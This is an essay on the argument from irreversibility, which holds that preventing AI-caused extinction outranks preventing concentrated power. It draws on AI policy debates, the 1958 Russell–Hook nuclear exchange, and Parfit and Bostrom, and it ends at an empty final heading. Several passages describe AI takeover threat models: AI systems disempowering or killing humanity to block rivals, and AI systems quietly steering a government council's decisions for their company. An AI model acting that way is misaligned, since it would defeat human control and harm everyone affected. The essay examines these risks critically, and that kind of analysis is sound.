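# Extinction, concentrated power and the argument from irreversibility

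## The argument and what its terms mean

Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, think the worst such harm would be human extinction. Many of them want governments to restrict the most advanced AI, or to halt its development until someone knows how to control it. Critics object that whoever enforced these measures would hold a dangerous amount of power. The argument from irreversibility is a reply to those critics. Its shortest form is that people can replace a bad government but nobody can bring back an extinct species, so preventing extinction comes first.

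In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcast host Liron Shapira then brought together Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, and Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

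Ball argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban would have to exempt some specially approved group. That group would have a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". (Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had raised a similar worry about AI regulation in 2023.) Later in the debate, Ball named tyranny as his nightmare scenario, ahead of losing the AI race to China. He pictured a state run by a few people who control a tool of violence, with a protected middle class living off rents and a large underclass with very little say. He thought licensing rules for AI would make this outcome substantially more likely.

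Tegmark based his case on a comparison with nuclear war. In the worst case, he said, a nuclear war with Russia would kill about 99% of Americans and leave some three million alive, whereas losing control of superintelligence "really is game over". Societies learned to regulate cars after people died in them, and he thinks learning from mistakes in this way fails for any technology where even one mistake is too many.

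David Krueger has said something close to the other half of the argument, about concentrated power. He is a computer scientist who helped found the UK's AI Safety Institute and now campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. In 2026 Henri Mattila put it to him, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that such limits would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Krueger said that the end of humanity worries him most. He also described a future in which a very small number of people have all the power, and said such situations were "probably going to be transient".

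### The argument in steps

Written out, the reply has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can undo extinction.
2. People can undo a concentration of power.
3. Other things equal, society should prevent an irreversible loss before a reversible one.
4. Therefore, where preventing extinction conflicts with preventing a concentration of power, preventing extinction takes priority.

Premises 1 and 2 together make up the irreversibility asymmetry, and both are factual. The premise about extinction hardly needs evidence, since it follows from what "extinction" means. The premise about power is empirical and could be false, because it depends on how regimes have ended in the past and whether advanced AI would change that. Premise 3 is moral. Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject it, for instance because they think, as some people do, that a world of permanent, brutal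 oppression would be worse than a world with no people.

The qualifier "other things equal" matters because two dangers are rarely equally probable. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if governments impose no safety standards, while Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Ball could therefore accept every premise and still oppose the ban, because a tiny chance of an irreversible loss may matter less than a large chance of a reversible one.

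Some advocates drop the qualification. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, but it doesn't show that the priority should be overriding. Everything else also becomes meaningless to a person who dies in a car crash, and people still drive. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the more modest claim that even where experts disagree about the odds, extinction would be so catastrophic that it requires special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is infinitesimal. His claim leaves open how much else should be given up to provide that attention.

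The conclusion also applies only where the two aims conflict, and whether they do is a factual question. Rose Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that some measures serve both. Alignment audits, which check whether an AI system is pursuing aims that someone has hidden in it or that it picked up by accident, make it harder for AI systems to seize power and harder for a company boss to use them to do the same. The argument doesn't apply to such measures. It also assumes that the restriction in question lowers the risk of extinction. Ball doubts this too, and thinks a system of advance approval could well be worse for safety than having no such system.

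### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lock-in

Extinction here means the death of every human being. People in these debates often use looser terms. When Shapira asked Tegmark and Ball for their probability of "doom", his examples were human extinction and a disaster that kills half of humanity and returns the rest to living as cavemen. Tegmark asked whether a "permanent 1984" would count. Ball answered about AI systems taking control and killing large numbers of people. Of these four outcomes, only extinction clearly satisfies the premise that nobody can undo the loss.

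The gap is widest for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. A takeover might kill everyone, but Krueger also lists outcomes in which people survive on the margins, perhaps in much smaller numbers, confined to Earth, or treated as humans now treat pets or farm animals. Calling these outcomes irreversible requires an argument that the survivors could never recover, which doesn't follow from the permanence of extinction. That argument may be a good one, because the survivors would face an opponent more capable than they are.

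Existential catastrophe is a broader term than extinction, and it has two standard definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea in 2002, has since defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth before its time, or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of developing in a desirable way. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a dystopia from which they cannot escape as the three forms this can take.

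The definitions differ most clearly in a case where AI systems kill every human being and then build a rich and admirable civilisation of their own. Under Bostrom's definition, intelligent life that began on Earth has survived, so the event is an existential catastrophe only if the new civilisation falls far short of what could have been. Under Ord's definition, humanity's potential is gone. However, Ord's "humanity" includes new kinds of moral agent that people bring into being, which narrows the difference.

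Ord and Bostrom both define existential catastrophe in a way that includes permanent tyranny, which is a difficulty for the argument. Ord counts what he calls an enforced dystopia, a world that a small group wants and imposes on everyone else, if nobody can get out of it. Bostrom's definition covers it too, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of potential. So "preventing existential catastrophe comes first" is a different claim from "preventing extinction comes first". The first claim also gives priority to preventing permanent tyranny, so anyone who treats the two as interchangeable unknowingly gives up the asymmetry between extinction and permanent tyranny.

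Lock-in is the usual word for that kind of permanence. A regime or a set of values is locked in when it is very likely to persist for a very long time. A locked-in regime could still end, and good institutions can be locked in as well as bad ones. Most of the current worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Some researchers think AGI could keep a regime's aims fixed for far longer than any human ruler has.

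The opposite property is recoverability, which depends on how likely people are to undo a bad state later and how much they have lost by then. A tyranny that falls after three centuries has been undone, but about a dozen generations have lived under it. A bad state can also end without people recovering from it. Krueger's word "transient" leaves open what comes next, and elsewhere in the same interview he predicts that the people who gain most by handing their decisions to AI will end up as mere conduits for it. Rule by a few could therefore be transient because AI systems displace the few.

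### Three senses of "can be undone"

The premise that people can undo a concentration of power has at least three possible meanings. It may mean that an end to the regime is possible, in the sense that someone is still alive and nothing in logic or physics stops them from changing how they are governed. It may also mean that an end is likely, or that an end is likely soon enough to help the people who are suffering.

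Some invented numbers show how much these differ. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling in its first year, and its rulers entrench themselves so well that the chance halves every year after that. It could fall at any moment, but the chance that it ever falls is only about 4%. A regime with a steady 0.01% chance of falling each year is certain to fall given unlimited time, but the average wait is 10,000 years, and the chance that it falls within the next fifty is about 0.5%. A regime with a steady 2% chance each year lasts fifty years on average, which is well within the range of ordinary history. Even then, someone with fifty years left to live has a 36% chance of dying under it.

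The end of a regime comes too late for the people it has killed. Hadshar gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Cambodia recovered, in the sense that the regime fell and the country went on, so the premise is true of Cambodia, but it is false of the victims. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that extinction is the same loss for everybody, with no country left to go on. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that the asymmetry is only between outcomes for humanity and does not apply to the individual victim.

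The argument is weakest when it uses "undo" in a strong sense for extinction and a weak sense for power. Nobody can undo extinction in any sense. If saying that people can undo concentrated power means only that it could end, the claim is close to trivially true, since any tyranny with living subjects passes. But then the moral premise loses its appeal, because there is little reason to treat a loss as less urgent merely because someone might reverse it in 10,000 years. To give the premise force, the defender has to claim that people are likely to undo concentrated power within some tolerable time, and that claim needs evidence. Many writers on the subject already treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence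 Research Institute, call AI takeover a "more irreversible" risk than AI-assisted oppression, which implies that oppression is somewhat irreversible too.

### Three things called concentration of power

Whether the evidence exists depends on the kind of power meant. Critics and defenders use "concentration of power" for at least three arrangements, and people have very different means of undoing each one.

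One kind of concentrated power is legal authority over AI, held by a regulator or a treaty body. The people in charge can forbid a training run or inspect a data centre, and everyone else keeps their vote, their job and their courts. Legislatures can repeal such powers and states can withdraw from treaties, so the premise that people can undo the concentration looks strong here in all but the most demanding sense. Defenders of a ban also deny that it concentrates much power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, that one more ban would add little to it, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The treaties Yudkowsky and Soares favour would also stop governments from building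 superintelligence. This answers Ball only if no group is exempt, because an approved laboratory that could continue the research would hold the monopoly he describes.

That monopoly would be a different arrangement, in which a single company or state project controls the leading AI. Its power would come from capability, which a statute can't simply repeal. To end it, rivals would have to catch up, or a government would have to break up the leader while the government is still the stronger of the two. Hadshar thinks the outcome depends largely on whether AI systems that do AI research set off a feedback loop, with each generation building a better one. If the loop is strong, the first developer to start it might gain a lasting lead, but if it dies out, the others would catch up. Whether the monopoly could be undone therefore depends on an unsettled technical question that the history of governments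 does little to answer.

The most serious form of concentrated power is a few people using AI to rule a country or the world. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a range of outcomes, from a fairly broad set of organisations holding the real power while elections stop mattering much, to a handful of people controlling every important political decision. She said she wouldn't worry about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its present level. She fears systems that can do nearly all human work, because most people would then have no labour to withhold. If she is right, many of the ways people have ended bad governments would no longer work, and the premise that people can undo this kind of power may be true only in the sense that an end is possible.

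So the same four-step argument can be persuasive as a defence of a licensing office and weak as a defence of a world government with exclusive control of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering a worry about one arrangement with facts about another. For example, Ball says that licensing makes tyranny more likely. Pointing out that parliaments can abolish licensing offices doesn't answer him, because he claims that the office is a step towards something they couldn't abolish.

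How likely that step is remains a matter of judgement. Hadshar imagines the US government, afraid of China, putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. Within a few years its executives could take over outright, but they have no need to, because the systems already steer every major decision in their favour. She also warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. But she notes that a few people who seized control of one government might still be far from deciding everything, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

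## Russell and Hook on nuclear war and communist rule, 1958

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued over much the same comparison. They weighed a nuclear war that killed everyone, which would be irreversible, against worldwide Soviet rule, which people might one day undo. Russell, the British logician and Nobel laureate, was 85 and had just helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Hook taught philosophy at New York University. He had embraced communism as a young man and written two books on Marx in the 1930s, but by the 1950s he was one of the best-known anti-communists in American universities.

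Russell had spent the winter campaigning against the hydrogen bomb. His open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, quoted in Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, warned that humanity was on a road "ending only in a bottomless precipice". In February 1958 he told a rally that the human race had an even chance of lasting another forty years. He said that unless America and Russia both banned the bomb, deterrence would fail and "mankind will be wiped out", according to an Associated Press report in International Socialist Review (1958).

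Russell also wrote in 1958 that if communist domination and human extinction were the only alternatives left, domination would be the lesser evil. His critics often omitted this condition. Christianity Today (1958) repeated a report in *Time* that Russell expected nuclear disarmament to bring communist domination and preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. It treated this view as a new low in moral expediency.

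Russell and Hook's exchange ran in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist American magazine. Hook opened it on 7 April with "A Foreign Policy for Survival". One entry in the Russell Archives dates this article 12 May, but the archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004) lists a letter showing that the magazine had sent it to Russell by 10 April. Russell's reply, "World Communism and Nuclear War", appeared on 26 May, followed directly by Hook's "A Free Man's Choice". According to the Russell Archives, the issue of 7 and 14 July carried a second round, with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's answer, "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

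In a handwritten note, now in the Russell Archives, Russell later said the quarrel was over whether "the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory". Hook restated his side in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a Partisan Review symposium of fifteen writers, and referred readers back to his debates with Russell. In the symposium, he mainly denied that anyone had to choose between extermination and a communist victory.

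### Russell's argument from an unknown future

In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell argued that nobody knows the future and that, as long as people survive, it may turn out immensely better than the past. His example was the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated the horrible time of Genghis Khan from the admirable time of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, so history could not settle the matter. He held to his view because he thought any chance of a better world depends on hope. He said this was "not a logical argument", though he thought most people would find it convincing.

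Part of it is more logical than he allowed. Suppose extinction has a value of zero. If every life under communist rule would still be worth living, communist rule is better than extinction even if it never improves, and Russell doesn't need the example of Kublai Khan. He needs the chance of improvement only if life under the tyranny might be worse than no life. In that case, the argument also needs estimates of how likely the improvement is and how long people would wait for it, and "we do not know the future" gives neither estimate. Russell's argument establishes only one of the previous section's three senses of "can be undone", that an end is possible.

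Russell's Mongol example doesn't add much. The dates are roughly right, since Genghis ruled until 1227 and his grandson Kublai from 1260. But Kublai was a conqueror too, who completed the conquest of southern China in 1279 and twice sent fleets against Japan. Mongol emperors ruled China until rebels drove them out in 1368, so the southern Chinese waited about ninety years for the end of a rule that Russell treats as already redeemed. At best the example shows rulers becoming milder, which is worth having but falls well short of subjects regaining their freedom.

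The Mongols also never ruled the world. An Egyptian army beat one of theirs in 1260, and Kublai spent his first years as khan fighting his own brother for the title. Enemies abroad and rivals at home give rulers reasons to treat their subjects better, and a single world government might not have those reasons. Russell also chose one succession out of many. In North Korea, power has passed from grandfather to grandson since 1948 without comparable softening. Russell's example shows that harsh rule can soften, but judging how often it does requires the wider record of how regimes have ended.

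By 1958 Stalin had been dead for five years, and Khrushchev's rule was plainly less murderous. Some of Hook's opponents argued that a communist victory had therefore become a smaller evil. Hook replied in *Partisan Review* that if they thought nuclear war was the greatest of all evils, they would give in to Stalin just as they would to Khrushchev, so the change of leader couldn't be their real reason. This is a good point against anyone who mentions the thaw merely to make surrender sound more bearable. It is less damaging to Russell, who could treat the thaw as evidence that communist rule can change, which is what his hope rests on. But in June, between the two rounds in *The New Leader*, Hungary's communist government executed Imre Nagy, who had led the country during the 1956 uprising.

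### Russell's earlier willingness to threaten war

Ten years earlier, Russell had ranked the dangers differently. Hayhurst (1991), in *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric before and after Stalin's Death*, notes at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell proposed pressuring the Soviet Union into accepting the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic weapons under international control. In November 1947 he wrote to Einstein that the only hope of peace, a slender one, lay in frightening Russia. In May 1948 he told an American professor, Walter Marseille, that a Soviet invasion would send nearly all educated Western Europeans to Siberian labour camps. "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established," he wrote, and he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He later called his proposal "the worst thing" he had ever said.

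Hook (1962) reminded Russell that he had once urged the West to use its monopoly of atomic weapons as a threat, and that the West had instead offered to give the monopoly up to an international body.

Russell's two positions can be reconciled. In 1948 only the United States had the bomb, and a war would have killed millions without ending the species. By 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and Russell thought a war would kill everyone. A person could have believed in both years that extinction is worse than Soviet rule and that Soviet rule is worse than a war most people survive.

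That defence has a problem, though. If Soviet rule might mellow within a generation, as Russell argued against Hook, it might also have mellowed if it had spread in 1948. It is then hard to see what justified threatening a war to stop it. The Soviet bomb doesn't fully explain Russell's change of position either. In 1952, three years after the first Soviet atomic test, he still wrote that he would resist the spread of Soviet tyranny to the West "at almost any cost". Hayhurst points out that Russell made small but significant revisions to his anti-communist pamphlets after Stalin died. Russell had probably changed his estimate of how bad and how lasting Soviet rule would be, as well as his estimate of the war.

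### Hook's case against choosing between war and surrender

Russell wrote in his autobiography that Hook believed Russian world rule would be so dreadful that "it would be better the human race should cease to exist". This is a hostile summary. Hook (1962) began from human freedom, by which he meant people's ability to choose their way of life and to say no to tyranny. He admitted that the West had many injustices, but thought people could remove them as long as elections and consent still worked. So Hook, like Russell, valued the ability to correct mistakes, but he thought it depended on democratic institutions, while Russell thought it depended on human survival.

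Hook called the idea that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", since the West was at the time both free and at peace. He thought the balance of terror could last until both sides agreed to controlled disarmament. His reason was that the Soviet leaders, as he saw them, expected to win without a war and doubted the loyalty of their own people, and even more that of the nations they held captive. He concluded that they would start a war only if they were sure of an easy victory, so there would be no all-out war while the free world kept the strength and the will to resist.

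Hook also thought that surrender might not prevent nuclear war. He argued that if Western campaigners announce that they will disarm whatever Moscow does, Moscow loses its reason to accept controls. A communist world might not be peaceful either, because China would one day have nuclear weapons and was unlikely to treat the Kremlin as patiently as the West had. The West could then end up "*both* Red and Dead". China tested its first bomb in 1964, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought over their border in 1969. The danger was real, but neither government used a nuclear weapon.

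The part of Hook's case that bears most directly on recoverability concerns what would happen after a surrender. Suppose the whole world is under communist rule and people try to resist. Hook gave reasons to expect them to fail:

- Resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still hostile to him, and a world government would leave none.
- A communist dictatorship organises its own underground movement, the better to destroy the real one.
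- A government that alone held nuclear weapons could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed.

Those who had argued for surrender because nobody could survive a refusal would then have the same reason to hand over the fighters. Hook imagined them telling the fighters that true heroism meant giving themselves up to save the women and children.

Russell could answer that a threat to destroy one region is not a threat to end the species, so someone who considers extinction the worst outcome could still support resistance at that stage. This answer is uncomfortable because the people of that region would have to accept a risk that Russell did not want the West to run. It also doesn't address Hook's other reasons. If a world regime has no free country outside it and informers throughout the opposition, people may have very little chance of undoing it, whatever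 risks they are willing to take.

Hook's last argument was that survival isn't the highest value. He described his opponents as holding that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody will be left alive. In Partisan Review he compared this view to saying that people may behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats once all hands on a ship seem lost. He was surely right that moral rules still bind people who are about to die, but his example doesn't show that anyone may take a step that kills everyone else on the ship in order to keep those rules.

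Hook also thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. If many people would survive, Russell's comparison between extinction and everything else did not apply to nuclear war. Neither man could have settled the question in 1958, because scientists did not publish the first detailed calculations of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, until 1983.

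### "Better red than dead"

The public version of the quarrel was the slogan "better red than dead", in which red meant communist. The earliest printed use traced in Word Histories' *'better red than dead'* (2018) is from an Ohio newspaper of 7 July 1958, the same day as the second round of the exchange in *The New Leader*. The paper was reporting a state election in West Germany, which Chancellor Adenauer's party won. Adenauer had accepted tactical atomic weapons, and the socialists had campaigned against them on lines "sometimes described as" better red than dead. Russell, who is often credited with the phrase, attributed it in 1961 to "West German friends of peace".

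The reverse slogan, "Better Dead than Red", is older and began as a joke. In 1930 *The Nation* mocked a manufacturer who held morning prayers in his factory to keep out dangerous ideas, and proposed the slogan as an epitaph for workers who starved. In September 1959 a woman at a Chicago rally against Khrushchev's visit said it in earnest. It became popular across the United States during Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, according to Poster House's *I'd Rather Be Red Than Dead*.

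Some people did prefer the extinction of the whole species to communist rule. Russell recalled a BBC discussion in which Eleanor Roosevelt said she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to communism, a passage reprinted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*. George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the policy of containing the Soviet Union, told an interviewer that it was better to be red than dead. *Civil Defense*, a commentary on that interview, replied, as Hook had, that the United States had so far managed to be neither.

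Many opponents of "better red than dead" could have accepted it as a ranking of two outcomes, but it becomes a problem when people use it as advice. Another contributor to the 1962 symposium in Partisan Review pointed out that in practice the declaration was likely to mean choosing near-certain communist domination of the world. Someone can prefer domination to extinction and still refuse to accept near-certain domination to escape a small chance of extinction.

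The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who also wrote for the symposium, disliked both slogans. She argued that people may choose between liberty and death for themselves, but not for the whole human race. This is the best reply to Hook's praise of those who died fighting tyranny, because they staked their own lives, while a nuclear war would stake everyone's, including those of people not yet born. Still, Arendt did not side with Russell. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST, she wrote that an old truth which no longer applies "does not become any truer by being stood on its head".

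Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who had taught Arendt, published a book on the bomb in 1958, which appeared in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He compared the threat that the bomb would destroy life with the threat that totalitarian rule would make life not worth living. He did not accept that total destruction was simply the worse of the two, so he would not commit in advance to submitting rather than risking it. He hoped that a moral change in people would keep them from ever having to choose.

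Jaspers and Russell differ mainly over whether total rule would last. A tyranny that ends after sixty years does not deprive humanity of a life worth living, however much it took from those who lived and died under it. Jaspers can equate total rule with extinction only if it would be permanent, or would damage people so deeply that they could not recover when it ended. In the terms of the previous section, he treated total rule as an existential catastrophe, and Russell denied that it would be one.

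### The end of Soviet rule

Soviet rule ended in December 1991, 74 years after the revolution, without a nuclear war. Russell had died in 1970, and Hook in July 1989, four months before the Berlin Wall opened.

The outcome supports part of what Russell said. The Soviet regime softened after Stalin, and when it collapsed, its leaders gave up power mostly without using force, although they had thousands of nuclear weapons and a large secret police. Hook's picture of rulers who would threaten to destroy whole communities did not fit Mikhail Gorbachev, though it might have fit somebody else. In June 1989 China's communist leaders sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and their party still governs the country. The Soviet and Chinese parties had both softened after Stalin and Mao died, so softening alone doesn't explain why people got rid of one and not the other.

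Soviet communist rule also took a long time to end. Someone who was twenty at the revolution in 1917 would have been 94 when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the people Stalin killed did not live to see the change.

Hook's forecast was closer in detail to what happened. He wrote in Partisan Review that a strong, free society outside Soviet borders would always be "a source of infection" for Soviet citizens who still loved freedom. He thought the best hope was that the people of the communist world would in time win their own freedom while the West fought a holding action. An earlier essay in Partisan Review (1957) had predicted that dissidents in communist countries, who now saw Soviet internationalism as Russian imperialism, would treat the struggle for liberal reform as one for national liberation. The Soviet satellite states in Eastern Europe threw off communist rule from 1989,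 and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into its fifteen national republics.

But the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence for Hook than it seems. Russell's even chance of lasting forty years amounts to a steady risk of about 1.7% a year, which gave humanity about a 56% chance of reaching the end of 1991. Perfectly safe deterrence would have made that chance 100%, so survival favours that view over Russell's by less than two to one. If the extinction Russell feared had happened, nobody would be here to count it against Hook. Hook's reasoning also dealt with leaders who choose war because they expect to win. It hardly covered accidents and misjudgements, and in October 1962, some months after his essay appeared, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two governments close to a war that neither wanted.

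Events did not test Russell's central claim either, because he was asking what would happen if communist rule covered the world, and it never did. When the Soviet Union fell, there were richer and freer countries beside it, whose broadcasts its citizens could hear and whose armed forces its leaders were struggling to match. Hook had argued that people could not get rid of a communist government once no such countries were left, and the events of 1991 do not show that he was wrong.

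## The case for putting extinction first

People who put extinction by AI ahead of concentrated power make a comparison much like Russell's, with superintelligence in place of the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues make it most directly in their treaty proposal, which begins with the dangers of AI as an increasingly capable tool. Rapid automation might destabilise economies, and new military capabilities might tempt states to strike first. Malicious people might use AI for large cyberattacks or to develop new biological weapons. Governments might use it for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, concentrating power to an extreme degree. Scher and colleagues think these dangers could lead to unprecedented catastrophes but that "humanity can probably survive them".

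They call the remaining danger "greater and more irreversible". They think AI systems might stop being passive tools and become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that this would plausibly end in extinction. The systems might kill everyone on purpose, for instance to stop people from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

"Can probably survive" is a weaker claim than "can undo". A species can survive under a police state indefinitely, and the passage gives no reason to expect that people would get rid of one. Later in the same paper, they warn that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might impose permanent authoritarian rule. The two passages are compatible, because the oppression on their list comes from AI that is a tool and not yet a superintelligence. They have therefore ranked extinction only above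 the milder kind of concentrated power.

Bengio tells people who fear losing to a rival country that if humanity loses control of a superintelligence, "it won't matter what kind of political system one prefers". He does consider democracies much better than autocracies at protecting human rights, and he accepts that AI might help autocrats stay in power or even bring about an autocratic world government. But he worries that governments will neglect the larger danger because it is unfamiliar. They have centuries of experience with armed rivals but none with losing control of a machine, so they may dismiss that risk as speculation.

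For some advocates, the case for putting extinction first hardly depends on irreversibility. Krueger (2026) called extinction "an overriding priority" and said that, without a change of course, human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. He thinks measures short of an international ban may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level". Anyone who shares his estimate would put extinction first even if concentrated power were just as permanent. The argument from irreversibility matters more to people who think extinction is fairly unlikely.

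### The treaty proposal

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development from reaching superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two widely used models released in 2025, took roughly four and five times the upper limit. The treaty would ban new training runs of that size, but people could keep using existing models.

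To check compliance, the coalition would track down the world's existing AI chips and record new ones as factories make them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could go further to disrupt a project it believed was heading for superintelligence.

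The treaty would also ban some research. Better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after ten years a developer could match today's models with about 1/59,000 of the computing, and inspectors could no longer find dangerous projects by looking for large collections of chips. The coalition would therefore also track the researchers, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the paper's estimate. This part of the plan most resembles the powers critics fear. The paper acknowledges that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but argues that the present course carries more.

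The halt would last until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. One suggested test is whether alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had years of success. Governments could also refuse to lift the halt until they had dealt with concentration of power. The halt would give people time to work on both dangers, so its supporters need not choose between them.

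Their basic justification is that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The 10% figure is open to dispute. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, assuming that someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Most gave less. Bengio cites a median of 5%. He uses it to answer the charge that worrying about AI is like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a negligible probability decisive. He argues that 5% isn't negligible and that the losses don't have to be infinite to justify precautions.

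The comparison with nuclear safety doesn't depend on irreversibility either. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would justify very costly precautions even if another species were certain to rebuild civilisation afterwards. But the comparison doesn't show what to do when the precautions carry some chance of a lasting tyranny. Anyone who puts extinction first has to explain why it is so much worse than that tyranny, and philosophers have supplied most of the explanation.

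### Parfit's comparison

In the nuclear debate of the 1950s, people mostly discussed what would happen to those alive at the time. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) later objected that the choice between "red" (living under communism) and "dead" (dying in a nuclear war) was too narrow, because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. He thought the argument against nuclear deterrence should rest on a comparison that included both.

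Two years earlier, the British philosopher Derek Parfit had published the best-known version of this comparison in his book *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater.

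Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Counting only deaths gives the opposite answer. With today's population, the war that kills 99% would kill about 7.9 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 80 million more. But Parfit also counted the future that extinction would prevent. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If 1% survived, their descendants might still live through almost all of human history, which would be lost if everyone died.

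Someone can accept Parfit's ranking without thinking that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. The philosopher David Thorstad lists other reasons for the ranking in *High risk, low reward*. Extinction would leave humanity's projects unfinished for ever and end every nation, culture and family, along with art and science. However, these reasons don't get stronger as the number of future people grows, so someone who relies on them can say that extinction is a uniquely terrible loss but will find it harder to say that it is millions of times worse than anything else.

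To apply Parfit's reasoning to concentrated power, the defender replaces the war that kills 99% of people with a tyranny. If the tyranny eventually ends, it is a disaster for the people who live under it but leaves nearly all of the future intact. This helps explain the premise that irreversible losses come first, because a temporary tyranny destroys only a small part of the possible future that extinction would eliminate entirely.

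The substitution leaves out the fact that the subjects of a tyranny live under people with the means and motive to prevent their recovery, whereas nobody is trying to stop the survivors of Parfit's war from rebuilding. Parfit's argument therefore depends, as Russell's did, on the tyranny being likely to end or on life under it being worth living.

### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom turned this way of thinking into a rule for action. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, he first argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral totalist utilitarians. These are people who want the greatest possible total wellbeing, count the wellbeing of additional people towards that total, and treat a one-in-ten chance of a benefit as worth a tenth of the benefit. Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for anyone acting for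 the good of the world as a whole. The rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom argued for this priority with a calculation. Suppose one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then save 100 million lives on average.

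On these assumptions, almost any temporary tyranny is worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction. A tyranny that was certain to happen, lasted three centuries and made life worthless for everyone would remove only three ten-millionths of the future's value, because a billion years contains ten million centuries. People should therefore accept it in exchange for any reduction in the probability of extinction larger than about one in three million. Some readers will take this as proof of how much extinction matters, while others will conclude that the method is flawed because it gives three hundred years of universal misery so little weight.

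Bostrom's rule puts preventing extinction ahead of preventing temporary tyranny, but not ahead of preventing permanent tyranny, which he also counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 2% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 5%. The chance of an acceptable outcome would fall from 94% to 93%, so anyone who follows the rule should reject the halt. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, reject the rule altogether, partly because they think decisions can permanently change the value of the future even without an existential catastrophe.

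### Effects that fade

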